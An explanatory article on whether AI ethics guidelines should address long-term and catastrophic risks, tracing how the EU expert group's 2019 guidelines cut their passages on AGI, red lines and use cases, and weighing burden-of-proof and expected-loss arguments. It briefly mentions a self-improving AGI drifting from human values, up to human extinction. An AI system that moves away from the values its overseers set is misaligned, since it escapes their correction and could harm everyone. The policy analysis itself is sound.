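# Should AI ethics guidelines cover long-term and catastrophic risks, and why do official documents drop them?

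## What AI ethics guidelines are and what "long-term risk" means in them

AI ethics guidelines are non-binding documents in which a government, an international body or an expert group sets out how people should develop and use artificial intelligence. Most list principles, such as transparency, fairness and privacy, and explain what each requires. Some add a checklist for the engineers and managers who apply them. Drafters have disagreed over whether guidelines should also discuss harms that may be decades away, harms on the scale of mass deaths, and technologies that do not yet exist. In the best-documented case, the European Union's 2019 guidelines, a group of 52 experts drafted material on these subjects and then cut it to a few sentences and a footnote.

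### Who writes guidelines, and for whom

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI and found that 88% had come out after 2016. Private companies issued 19, government agencies 18, and intergovernmental or supranational bodies eight, with the rest coming from universities, professional associations, non-profit groups and others. Companies can change the principles they write for their own staff whenever they like, so disputes over long-term risk have mattered most in documents from public bodies and the expert groups they appoint.

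Guidelines differ in whom they address, and many address a broad audience. Of the 84 documents, 27 addressed several groups, 24 addressed the issuer's own members or employees, and 13 named no audience. The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), from the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), listed companies, researchers, public services, individuals and governments among its addressees. This breadth matters for the argument over content because addressees differ in which risks they can act on. A hospital that buys diagnostic software can do something about biased data but very little about machines that may exist in thirty years, while a ministry that funds research can act on both.

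Guidelines are a form of soft law, meaning rules or principles that carry no legal penalty but can shape conduct and later law. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer on the legal options open to the Council of Europe and its member states, also lists recommendations, declarations, codes of conduct and quality labels as soft law. Governments like soft law because they can produce and revise it quickly, but enforcement is weak. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Gutierrez and Marchant counted 634 AI soft law programmes published between 2001 and 2019, more than a third of them from the public sector. Only about 30% of the 634 publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcing or implementing them. Hagendorff reviewed 21 major guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) and similarly argued that ethics in general has no means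 of enforcing its own demands.

Three other kinds of document cover some of the same topics. A summit declaration is a statement, usually short, that governments agree at an international meeting. It records shared intentions more than instructions for practitioners. Declarations and guidelines can overlap, and Jobin and colleagues counted the G7 leaders' Charlevoix statement on AI among their 84 documents. A technical standard is far more detailed. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard that specifies technical and organisational measures for managing AI systems. Organisations adopt it voluntarily, but an auditor can check whether they meet it, which is hard to do with a principle such as "be fair".

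Finally, statutes bind people whether or not they agree with them, and regulators and courts enforce them. But guidelines can influence statutes. In Recital 27 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, legislators cited the expert group's 2019 guidelines, described their seven principles as non-binding, and asked that the principles serve as a basis for codes of conduct under the Act. Pasqua traces the Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to the same guidelines. An omission from non-binding guidelines can therefore carry over into law, although legislators remain free to add what was left out.

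### Drafting by consensus

A committee or an assembly of states writes most official guidelines, often by consensus drafting, in which every member must accept the text or at least not block it.

Members of an expert group negotiate the wording of a document and then sign it together. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, describes this process in the EU expert group, which she coordinated for the European Commission. The group's rules of procedure called for consensus, and under the Commission's standard rules a group votes only if consensus proves impossible. Any member could decline to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but all of them signed. Yet the first page of the guidelines states that not every member necessarily agrees with every statement in them, and Smuha takes the consensus to cover the document as a whole. A reader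 can therefore infer from a signature that the member found the text acceptable overall, but it is much weaker evidence of what the member thought of a particular paragraph.

According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for organisers of student conferences, consensus in the General Assembly means that member states adopt a text without a vote. If even one of the 193 members asks for a vote, there is no consensus. Consensus is less strict than unanimity, because a state may dislike parts of a resolution, let it pass, and explain its reservations to the Assembly. About 80% of the Assembly's resolutions are adopted this way. The guide explains that the resolutions are not binding, so the best hope of seeing them carried out is for every state to agree to the same text.

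In the glossary of InforMEA, an information service on environmental treaties, consensus exists when no party formally objects, so a delegation that stays silent has effectively agreed. Much also depends on the chair, who, under the same definition, judges from the sense of the meeting whether consensus has been reached.

The main global text on AI ethics, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, came from a procedure of this kind. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, reports that its 193 member states adopted it by acclamation, without counting votes, in November 2021. They had settled its legal status before drafting began, when UNESCO's General Conference asked in 2019 for an instrument "in the form of a recommendation". The OECD's policy navigator, a catalogue of AI policies, describes implementation of the Recommendation as voluntary.

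### Four questions inside "long-term"

People who argue over whether guidelines should cover long-term risk often mean different things by the phrase. It can refer to harm from AI systems more advanced than today's, or to harm that unfolds over decades, whatever system causes it. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found both meanings in one definition by the policy researcher Miles Brundage. He defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is much more advanced.

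Prunkl and Whittlestone proposed replacing the pair of labels with four dimensions. Capability is how advanced the AI system is, impact is how far into the future the effects fall, certainty is how well people understand the issue rather than speculate about it, and extremity is how large the harm could be. All four are spectrums, and an issue can be near one end on capability and near the other on extremity. Capability and impact are competing readings of "long-term". Certainty and extremity, on their account, have more to do with why people choose to work on one problem instead of another.

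Three examples show how the dimensions can vary independently of each other. The first column concerns software that ranks job applicants and unfairly marks down some groups. The second concerns a person who uses an AI system to plan or carry out an attack with a pathogen. The last concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can build more powerful successors. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

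| | Biased hiring software | AI help with a biological attack | Self-improving AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Existing systems | Existing systems or ones somewhat beyond them | Far beyond the systems of 2018 |
| Impact | Immediate for the applicant, possibly decades for society | Possibly soon | Unknown; distant, in the view of drafters in 2018 |
| Certainty | High | Disputed | Lowest of the three |
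| Extremity | Limited in each case, large in total | Mass deaths | Up to human extinction |

These placements are rough, and Prunkl and Whittlestone concede that any such exercise rests on assumptions about questions nobody can yet answer well. Still, the table challenges the usual division between near-term and long-term problems. Hiring software is a standard near-term problem in terms of capability, but its effects may last. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects loses income, as well as experience that later employers will look for. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current systems could have "very long-lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality". A drafter who excluded every long-term impact would have to exclude these consequences too.

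A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, whenever it might occur. A catastrophe involving present-day technology could happen next year, so even a sound objection to discussing distant risks does not by itself count against discussing catastrophic ones. Existential risk is a narrower term for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A biological attack that killed a million people would be a catastrophe but would not come near that threshold.

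Self-improving AGI lies far along all four dimensions, which may be why it so often represents the whole category. A 2016 White House report referred to the "long-term concerns of AGI" as though the two belonged together by definition. In its 2018 draft, the EU expert group worried that such a system might lose its alignment with human values as it rebuilt itself, even if its designers had implemented those values carefully. The group also wrote that this prospect seemed to belong to "the very distant future". Such estimates go out of date as the technology advances, but the possible size of the harm does not depend on the date in the same way.

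Confusing these dimensions has led people to argue about different questions without realizing it. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni rejected the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity, citing survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not rely on superhuman AI being imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides actually disagreed about how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet, and that a survey about when superhuman AI might arrive could not settle either question.

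They also point out that the dimensions are not fully independent. Drafters who want to address the largest possible harms will often have to accept more speculation, because well-understood problems tend to be smaller. Much of the disagreement over guidelines comes down to whether drafters would rather accept that speculation or limit themselves to smaller problems.

### What the drafters were arguing about

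Drafters have argued over speculative applications and case studies as well as long-term risks. Speculative applications are technologies or uses that do not exist when the guideline is written, such as artificial consciousness in 2019. Case studies, or use cases, work through what the general principles require in one concrete use of AI, such as setting insurance premiums.

These categories overlap only partly. Inequality that hiring software entrenches over a generation is a long-term risk, but it involves no speculative technology. Artificial consciousness is speculative, but one of the main worries about it in the 2018 draft was that the systems themselves might suffer, which is not a threat to humanity. Case studies usually deal with products already on the market, but they could also cover a catastrophic risk, such as the misuse of AI in biology.

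One reason people argue over long-term concerns and use cases together is that the EU expert group put both in one document. Its 2018 draft named several speculative technologies in a passage on longer-term concerns and promised four use cases for the final version. A better reason, which would also apply to other documents, is that each addition makes a text more specific than a list of principles, and specific text is harder to agree on. Two people with opposed ideas of what fairness demands can both sign a principle of fairness. Across 84 documents, Jobin and colleagues found that issuers were converging on five principles (transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence or the avoidance of harm, responsibility, and privacy) but differed substantially over what those principles meant, why they mattered and how to put them into practice. A paragraph on AGI or a worked example about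 insurance leaves signatories much less room to interpret the text differently.

The EU group cut the long-term risks and the use cases for different reasons. Smuha recalls that members widely accepted the importance of assessing long-term risks but could not agree on whether AGI and artificial moral agents (systems that form moral judgements and act on them unaided) counted as such risks. The group had planned to test its checklist on several use cases but could not do so within its nine-month timetable. More time would have helped with the use cases, but it probably would not have ended the disagreement about AGI. An argument against speculation also would not justify cutting a worked example from medicine.

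Whether guidelines should cover long-term and catastrophic risks depends on how the material would help and burden their readers. Why official documents tend to drop it is a separate question about procedures, deadlines and interests, and the evidence comes from drafts, participants' accounts and comparisons between documents. Drafters may remove a passage because they judged it unhelpful or because a few of them would not sign a document that included it, and the published text looks the same either way. The omission of catastrophic risk from a guideline is therefore, on its own, poor evidence that the drafters thought the risk was small.

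## The EU guidelines of 2019: what was drafted, what was cut and who wanted it cut

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked it for two documents. The first was ethics guidelines for the people and organisations that develop, deploy or use AI systems, and the second was policy and investment recommendations for the EU institutions and member states. Several governments and organisations had already published principles by then. According to Smuha, the Commission wanted something more practical than another list of principles, so the plan included concrete material from the start.

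The Commission selected 52 experts from 28 countries. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, represented the European University Association in the group and noted that the group had only four philosophers. Slides he presented on 19 March 2019 divide the members into 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society (Metzinger, 2019). In *No red lines*, which AlgorithmWatch published in English translation, Klöver and Fanta also counted lobbying associations as industry and arrived at 26 industry members, half the group. Such counts depend on how one classifies borderline members, such as the independent consultant on the list. Affiliation can also be a poor guide to a member's views. Jaan Tallinn is listed under an investment company, but he had also co-founded a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge.

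The group had very little time for its size. It had to give the Commission a first draft six months after its first meeting, a final version three months later, and the second document before the summer. Smuha mentions another Commission expert group, on digital technology and labour markets, that also had nine months but only nine members. The AI group met nine times in person before adopting the guidelines, and some of its members criticised the schedule.

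### Red lines before the public draft

A red line is a use of AI that a document rules out regardless of its benefits. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, originally had the job of defining the red lines. They held several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as practised in China, automated identification of people by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

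An early version of the guidelines, leaked before the official draft, contained "Red Lines for the application of AI", according to *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields. In the official draft, which the AI HLEG published on 18 December 2018, the corresponding section was headed "Critical concerns raised by AI". The heading changed before the public consultation began, so the consultation cannot have caused the change.

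All four subjects survived under the new heading, but in weaker form. The group wrote that where neither existing law nor the protection of core values clearly justified identifying people, developers should assume that people had not consented to it. It was firmest on disguised systems, writing that people must always know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. It said that scoring of citizens by public authorities endangered freedom and autonomy, "especially when" it was disproportionate or had no clear purpose, and that people should ideally be able to opt out. It said that autonomous weapons raised fundamental ethical concerns, and it supported a European Parliament resolution calling for a common legally binding position. It also remarked that such weapons could reduce collateral damage, which a drafter of red lines would have left out because a red line applies whatever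 the benefits of crossing it.

At the head of the section, the members wrote that they had not agreed on how far the listed areas raised concerns, and that they might later shorten the list.

### Longer-term concerns in the public draft

The last item in the list, section 5.5, was "Potential longer-term concerns". It was the only item with its own warning, in which the group described the subsection as "highly controversial" among its members and asked the public for specific comments on it.

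According to the one-paragraph argument in 5.5, all current AI works within single domains and needs trained people to specify its targets. Looking further ahead, one can identify critical concerns, though these are speculative. From today's perspective such scenarios may be very unlikely, but some could be very harmful. Risk assessment therefore requires people to keep these areas in view and invest in reducing uncertainty about them.

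The group gave three examples and explained each in a footnote. The first was artificial consciousness, meaning AI systems with subjective experience. The group conceded that no theory of consciousness was widely accepted, but warned that conscious systems might suffer and might need rights, and added that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan had already declared that they aimed to build one. The second was artificial moral agents, which the group said did not exist yet but could make it harder to keep responsibility with humans. The third was self-improving AGI and the danger that it might drift away from human values. The group asked that research in this area follow safety conditions and an ethics of risk.

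A fourth footnote defined a "black swan" as a high-impact event so rare that nobody may ever have observed one. The group concluded that scientific methods could not compute the probability of such an event.

The paragraph's drafters had already conceded most of a sceptic's points about timing and likelihood. They called the concerns speculative, allowed that their probability might be very low, and placed all three technologies in what seemed the very distant future. A member who expected AGI in a century could have signed the paragraph, but one who thought AGI was not a coherent prospect at all would have found it harder to sign, because it still treated AGI as worth spending resources on. This fits the split Smuha recalls over whether these particular technologies counted as risks.

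### The consultation and the last meetings

The consultation was due to end on 18 January 2019, according to DataEthics' *EC High Level AI Expert Group Publishes First Draft of Ethics Guidelines*. It stayed open until 1 February, and the AI HLEG received more than 500 comments. Representatives of the member states also gave their views at a meeting on 22 January.

Smuha writes that the group could act on feedback where the comments agreed. For instance, several respondents wanted to know what to do when two principles conflict, so the group added a section on trade-offs. Other comments contradicted one another. Smuha's "most blatant example" is whether the document should include AGI and artificial moral agents, and if so how it should describe them. Respondents were split on this in much the same way as the group's members. They also disagreed about the tone, which some found too negative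 about AI and others too optimistic.

The group had asked the public for help with its most divisive passage, but the comments were split the same way the group was and gave neither side a reason to yield. The members still had to negotiate, and the timetable in Metzinger's slides left them about six weeks. They were to aim for agreement in principle on the first two chapters on 14 February and on the third later that month, settle the outstanding points on 18 and 19 March, and deliver the text to the Commission on 20 March.

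AGI and artificial moral agents were among those outstanding points. Smuha recalls that no other subject was discussed as much, and that the members debated it until the last hour of the last meeting. Metzinger also brought in outside help. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a blog post written the day after the guidelines were published, Häggström (2019) says that he and Metzinger worked together on some wording towards the end of the process, but that the final version did not include it.

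The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019) accompanied the guidelines, published on 8 April. The Commission reported that stakeholders had generally welcomed the guidelines' practical nature, and it did not discuss the disputes.

### What remained of the longer-term concerns

The final guidelines still have a passage called "Potential longer-term concerns". It consists of a few general sentences with two footnotes, one on the disputed examples and one on black swans.

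| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing of the concerns | Can be identified; speculative by nature | Can be hypothesised |
| Likelihood and harm | Probability possibly very low, harm possibly very high | High impact, uncertain development |
| Examples | Three, in the main text | A longer list, in a footnote |
| Reasons for worrying about each example | A footnote on each | None |
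| Disagreement | A notice above the passage, with a request for comments | A footnote: some people accept the examples, many others consider them unrealistic |
| Recommended response | Invest resources in reducing uncertainty | "Regular assessments" |
| Probability of a black swan | Impossible to compute scientifically | Usually possible to estimate, with high uncertainty |

Some reports overstated the cut. Klöver and Fanta wrote that the section had "disappeared completely" and that only a hint in a footnote was left. In a newspaper commentary excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger complained that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks". Both are slightly wrong, because the guidelines still include the heading and the advice to keep such concerns in mind and reassess them.

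The final text omits the explanations, which were the most informative part. Its readers learn that certain technologies worry some people, but not what could go wrong with any of them. It also omits the request that AGI researchers observe safety conditions, which was the only instruction in the passage that practitioners could have followed.

In the footnote on examples, the group also wrote that "some" members accept them and "many others" consider them unrealistic, which makes the worried members look like a minority. The group gave no numbers. In the draft, it had reported only that members disagreed, without suggesting which side was larger.

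Not every change weakened the passage. In the draft, the group suggested that the probability of these scenarios might be very low. The final version omits that suggestion and bases the case for attention on high impact combined with uncertainty. The new definition of a black swan is also better reasoned. Under the old one, nobody could compute the probability of such an event, so the group had little basis for suggesting that it might be very low. The new one allows rough estimates, which people can revise as the technology develops, and this gives regular assessments a purpose.

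But the final text does not specify who should carry out these assessments, how often, or what should happen as a result. The draft's call for investment was also vague, with no sum or funder named, but it did call for research to be funded, whereas holding a meeting could satisfy the final wording.

The passage on critical concerns also moved. In the December draft it came at the end of the first chapter, on ethical purpose, just before the key guidance that told readers to "remain vigilant" about those concerns. In the April version it came at the end of the document, after the assessment list and next to examples of the opportunities that AI offers, so a company could work through the principles, the requirements and the assessment list without reaching it.

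### Red lines in the final text

The group moved the disputed uses to the back of the document, along with the longer-term concerns. The document still covers the tracking of individuals, disguised AI systems and autonomous weapons, which the group again presented as matters for careful consideration.

In his slides of 19 March, Metzinger wrote that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more". He told Klöver and Fanta more broadly that the document contained no non-negotiable ethical principles at all. That claim goes too far, because the group wrote in the new section on trade-offs that certain fundamental rights and related principles "are absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise", with human dignity as the example. The group added that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the development and use of the system should not proceed in that form. Metzinger acknowledged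 in his slides that such situations can arise.

An absolute principle still restricts companies less than a red line would have. A company selling face recognition for use on crowds can argue that its product respects human dignity, and the guidelines let the company judge that for itself. It couldn't make a similar argument if the guidelines had ruled out the product.

### The four use cases

The third chapter of the draft contained a preliminary assessment list, a series of questions for teams working on AI systems. They covered such matters as who is accountable if things go wrong and whether a self-learning system has a "stop button". The group stressed that any such list needed tailoring to the application, and it promised to show how in four use cases:

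- diagnosis and treatment in healthcare
- autonomous driving and other autonomous movement
- insurance premiums
- profiling and law enforcement.

The group had chosen the four with input from its members and from the European AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum for anyone interested in AI policy. The final version was to include a separate assessment list for each.

None of them appeared. Metzinger wrote in his commentary that "genuine normative substance" had been "destroyed" at the level of long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies, and Häggström quotes the passage with approval. "Destroyed" is the wrong word for the case studies, because the public draft contained only their titles and a request for suggestions.

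Smuha puts this down to the nine-month timetable. The members were reluctant to publish an untested list as a finished product, so they proposed a pilot phase and the Commission agreed. The pilot began on 26 June 2019. Organisations could answer a survey, give in-depth interviews or send comments through the AI Alliance. According to the European Commission's web page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, the pilot closed on 1 December 2019 and the group presented its final Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in July 2020.

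That final list is a general self-assessment checklist. The pilot gave the group useful information about how organisations used its questions, but it gave readers no worked example, and many of the questions are hard to answer without one. One question in the draft was which definition of fairness applied to the system. A use case on insurance premiums would have had to pick a definition, or at least show what followed from each candidate, and that would have helped an insurer more than the question did.

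Lack of time probably explains most of this outcome, but perhaps not all of it. A case on police profiling would have reopened the argument about identification and red lines. Smuha does not mention anyone objecting to a case for that reason, however, and the pilot would have been a sensible response to the deadline even without such an objection.

### Who wanted the cuts

Metzinger blames industry. In his slides he described the guidelines as "strongly industry-dominated". Two years later, in *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), an interview with the German higher-education magazine Forschung & Lehre, he recalled that mainly the business representatives had stifled more serious ethical approaches.

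Ursula Pachl, who sat in the group for the European consumer organisation BEUC, supports Metzinger's account of the red lines. She told Klöver and Fanta that industry members were keen to play down the risks of AI, and that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include Google, Apple and Microsoft, declined to comment. Neither Pachl nor Metzinger is a neutral witness, since both lost this argument and Pachl's organisation often opposes DigitalEurope on regulation. Still, they represented different constituencies and gave the same account, and the companies had an obvious interest in avoiding a list of forbidden products. Industry was not entirely united, since Bergmann of Zalando had helped to write the red lines.

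Metzinger gave a more mixed account of the debate on autonomous weapons in 2021, saying that many members wanted restrictions while others preferred to leave the matter to national governments. He blamed the arms lobby for the later exclusion of autonomous weapons from the Commission's proposal for a law. However, a member could have wanted to leave defence to national governments without prompting from arms manufacturers.

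His explanation is weakest for the long-term passage. Klöver and Fanta's article otherwise criticizes industry, but it names two academics as the main opponents here. It says that Virginia Dignum, a specialist in AI ethics at Umeå University, and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in the document. The article gives no source for this. It quotes Metzinger, Pachl and a third member, Sabine Köszegi of the Technical University of Vienna, but neither Dignum nor Floridi. The evidence for the threats is therefore one outlet's report, possibly based on the word of people who disagreed with them.

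A month after the guidelines appeared, Floridi defended them in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. He cited Metzinger's commentary among the criticisms he meant to answer, and responded to complaints that the guidelines were weak because they were unenforceable and too general to be helpful. He did not mention the passage on longer-term concerns or any threat to leave, so the piece neither confirms nor contradicts the report.

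The outcome does not settle the matter either. Klöver and Fanta describe a threat to withdraw if the concerns remained, but Smuha states that every member signed, even though the concerns remained in shortened form. The shorter version and its sceptical footnote may have satisfied the objectors, or the threat may have been aimed only at the December wording or been less definite than Klöver and Fanta suggest.

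Smuha's account, which does not depend on the threats, suggests that the conflict was not simply between industry and everyone else. She writes that on the most controversial questions the dividing lines "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". Her two examples are AGI and the principle of beneficence, the instruction that AI should do good. Beneficence was one of five principles in the draft but is not among the four in the final version. Since beneficence is not about far-future AI, its removal suggests that members objected to other contested material as well as to speculation about the future.

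Smuha coordinated the group, so she had some reason to present its work favourably, and she does not say which members took which side. But she and the two journalists had very different sympathies, and both accounts indicate that academics were divided over AGI. Industry pressure alone is therefore unlikely to have removed the explanations. Most company representatives may also have wanted them gone and been content to let others object, but neither account describes the industry members' positions.

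Klöver and Fanta note that Floridi had recently been due to advise Google on its ethics board, and in his comment he disclosed research funding from Google Europe, along with grants from British and EU public bodies. Some critics might therefore attribute his objection to industry influence. These connections are relevant but weak evidence about his motives here, because a philosopher could think talk of conscious machines misguided without any influence from Google.

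Metzinger conceded to Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely but argued that this was no reason to ignore them. He and the members who wanted the passage cut held similar views of the probability, but they disagreed about whether a small chance of very large harm belonged in a document of this kind.

### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger connected the cuts to a broader accusation of ethics washing, which he defined in his slides as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, deter or replace regulation. He did not coin the term, and he aimed it at politicians as well as companies. In the newspaper commentary, he described the idea of "trustworthy AI" as decoration for an investment strategy, arguing that only people can be trustworthy.

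The group's timetable supports him. Klöver and Fanta report that the members broke off their discussion of legislation in November 2018 because they feared that the ethics guidelines would not be ready in time. So work on voluntary ethics delayed work on binding rules inside the group. Klöver and Fanta comment that the delay suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. They do not show that anyone planned it, and a tight deadline for two documents would have produced the same result.

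The delay was also fairly short. In June 2019 the group published its policy recommendations, which, as Smuha points out, called on the EU to explore binding regulation for the "critical concerns" in the guidelines. They also asked the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditing and advance oversight of systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Members who only wanted to avoid regulation would have had little reason to sign these recommendations.

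Smuha also defends the group by arguing that critics of the document's status should have addressed the Commission, because it had asked for non-binding guidelines and expert groups have no power to make law. In response to the criticism, the members appointed a small legal task force to separate legal duties from ethical ones in the text. They also kept the draft's statement that the guidelines were not meant to replace or deter regulation. Floridi argued that ethics can shape new legislation, help people interpret existing legislation, and go beyond what the law requires.

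These replies deal with the guidelines as a whole and don't settle whether some members used the process to avoid commitments they disliked. On the red lines, the testimony of Pachl and Metzinger suggests that some did. Metzinger said in 2021 that companies wanted only voluntary commitments and had openly threatened to leave Europe if regulation began. He also thought they had one good argument, that strict standards might drive research to countries with low ones.

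In 2019 Metzinger proposed spending 12.5% of "the investment" on a European ethics hub and a network across European universities, and he wanted the debate to continue at an academic level. He had an interest in this remedy because he represented those universities in the group. Moving the work there might have reduced the influence of companies, but it would not have produced agreement on the long-term passage if the academics were themselves split over AGI.

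Metzinger still signed the guidelines and recommended them. He told Klöver and Fanta that they were the best and most substantial document on the subject so far, and in his slides he called them an excellent first step. In the commentary he called them a compromise he was "not proud" of, but added that neither the United States nor China had anything comparable.

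## The case for including long-term and catastrophic risks

Metzinger thought the scenarios in the EU draft were very unlikely but still wanted them in the guidelines. Anyone who holds that position has to explain why a document for engineers, managers and officials should cover events its own drafters do not expect. Supporters have given several reasons, and a reader can accept some without the others. For example, a drafter who distrusts calculations about catastrophe may still want case studies.

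### The burden of proof

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to the editors of *Nature*, who had urged people in a 2023 editorial to stop talking about an AI doomsday and had described existential-risk narratives as fearmongering.

Price takes part of his reasoning from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observed that people set standards of proof according to how much harm a mistake would do. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one can kill the patient. Criminal courts place the burden of proof on the prosecution, and let some guilty people go as a result, because convicting an innocent person is worse. In Price's view, dismissing a real threat to humanity would do far more harm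 than investigating an imaginary one, so the burden falls on those who want to dismiss the threat to show that they are extremely unlikely to be mistaken. He says he is not taking a side on whether the threat is real.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather damaged the seals in its booster rockets, killing seven people. Engineers at the company that supplied the boosters had argued for hours against the launch, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price thinks threats to everyone should meet a much stricter standard and suggests commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, as a crude upper limit.

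*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses a scale that makes these figures easier to compare. A system that works safely with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) "nines of reliability", so one that works 90% of the time has one nine and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. On this scale, NASA's managers were aiming for five nines, their engineers thought they had two, and Price's aviation standard requires seven. For most products, another nine is eventually not worth paying for. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that existential risks have no such point, because humanity could not recover from even one failure.

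The aviation figure of "one in ten million" is a risk per flight, and AI has no equally clear unit. The unit could be one model release, one year of development or the entire transition to AGI, and the figure would set a different standard in each case. The comparison conveys how strict a standard Price has in mind, but a regulator could not apply it.

Critics can also object that the shuttle engineers had physical evidence about the seals, while estimates of AI risk rely on judgement. Price replies that this is a difference of degree. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. He recommends listening to experts and points out that many of the people worried about AI are leading scientists in the field.

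A 2018 blog post by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström shows a weakness in that advice. The computer scientist Peter Bentley had claimed that AI developers were best placed to dismiss fears of superintelligence. Häggström replied that hardly anyone thinks farmers are especially well placed to predict the future of agriculture. His objection applies equally to developers who fear superintelligence. The concern of prominent scientists is good evidence that the danger is not a fringe idea, but much weaker evidence for any particular probability.

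### Expected losses and invented probabilities

Supporters often make the argument from stakes by multiplying the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. The figures below are illustrative and do not estimate any real risk.

| Probability of the disaster | Expected deaths if it would kill 10 million | Expected deaths if it would kill 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 million | 800 million |
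| 1% | 100,000 | 80 million |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 8 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 80,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 800 |

A 0.1% chance of ten million deaths comes to 10,000 expected deaths, the same as a disaster certain to kill 10,000 people. The expected toll falls in proportion to the probability. If the chance of those ten million deaths were one in ten million, the expected toll would be one death, and few drafters would write a paragraph about it.

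But anyone can make up the inputs to an expected-value calculation. Suppose someone claims a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a million billion future lives. Multiplying the two numbers gives a million expected deaths, more than most present problems cause, and nobody can check either number. If tiny probabilities always count, a frightening enough story could justify banning almost anything. Writers on existential risk call this problem "Pascal's mugging".

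Price accepts that the objection is reasonable and gives two replies. The first is that people have to rely on experts to filter out made-up risks. The second is that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika mentioned that estimates at the time put existential risk from AI over the next century at a single-digit percentage.

Price's second reply was harder for the EU group to use because its drafters had suggested that the probability might be very low. The objection applies to a drafter who combines a very low probability with an enormous loss, but not to one who estimates the probability at a few per cent.

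The calculation has a second gap, separate from the invented numbers. Expected deaths measure the size of a problem, not how much a guideline would reduce it. If a paragraph in a guideline lowered the 0.1% risk in the table by a thousandth, to 0.0999%, it would save ten expected lives instead of 10,000. Saving ten lives would easily justify adding the paragraph, but only if the paragraph had some effect.

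So the argument needs a further reason to cover these risks in ethics guidelines, and Price gives one. NASA had procedures and committees for weighing engineers' warnings, even though they failed. Price wrote in 2023 that equivalent institutions did not yet exist for AI, so the responsibility had to rest for the time being with any body able to influence the discussion, such as scientific journals and national academies. An expert group that a government has asked to write guidelines seems to be such a body. This reason weakens as governments create specialised institutions, because drafters can then refer a difficult risk to people whose job is to assess it.

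### Acting before the effects are known

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it fairly cheaply, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Supporters of early guidance conclude that drafters who wait for certainty will act when change is hardest.

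Hendrycks and Mazeika give the internet as an example. Its designers wrote many of the early protocols without security in mind, and it remains far less secure than it could have been.

Something similar happens with official texts, because drafters borrow from earlier documents, as EU legislators did when they cited the expert group's seven principles in the AI Act. If a subject is missing from the first text, its supporters have to argue for it again in the second, probably against people who would rather not reopen agreed wording.

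But the Collingridge dilemma also favours caution about writing guidelines too soon. The drafters in 2018 knew less about advanced AI than later drafters would, and detailed rules for self-improving machines might have addressed the wrong danger. Premature warnings can also do harm. In its response to the EU consultation, the think tank Center for Data Innovation (2019) argued that a negative tone could put European students off careers in AI. It added that the guidelines should not "encourage alarmists to delay progress", and that Europe was unlikely to influence AI ethics worldwide unless it led in developing and adopting the technology.

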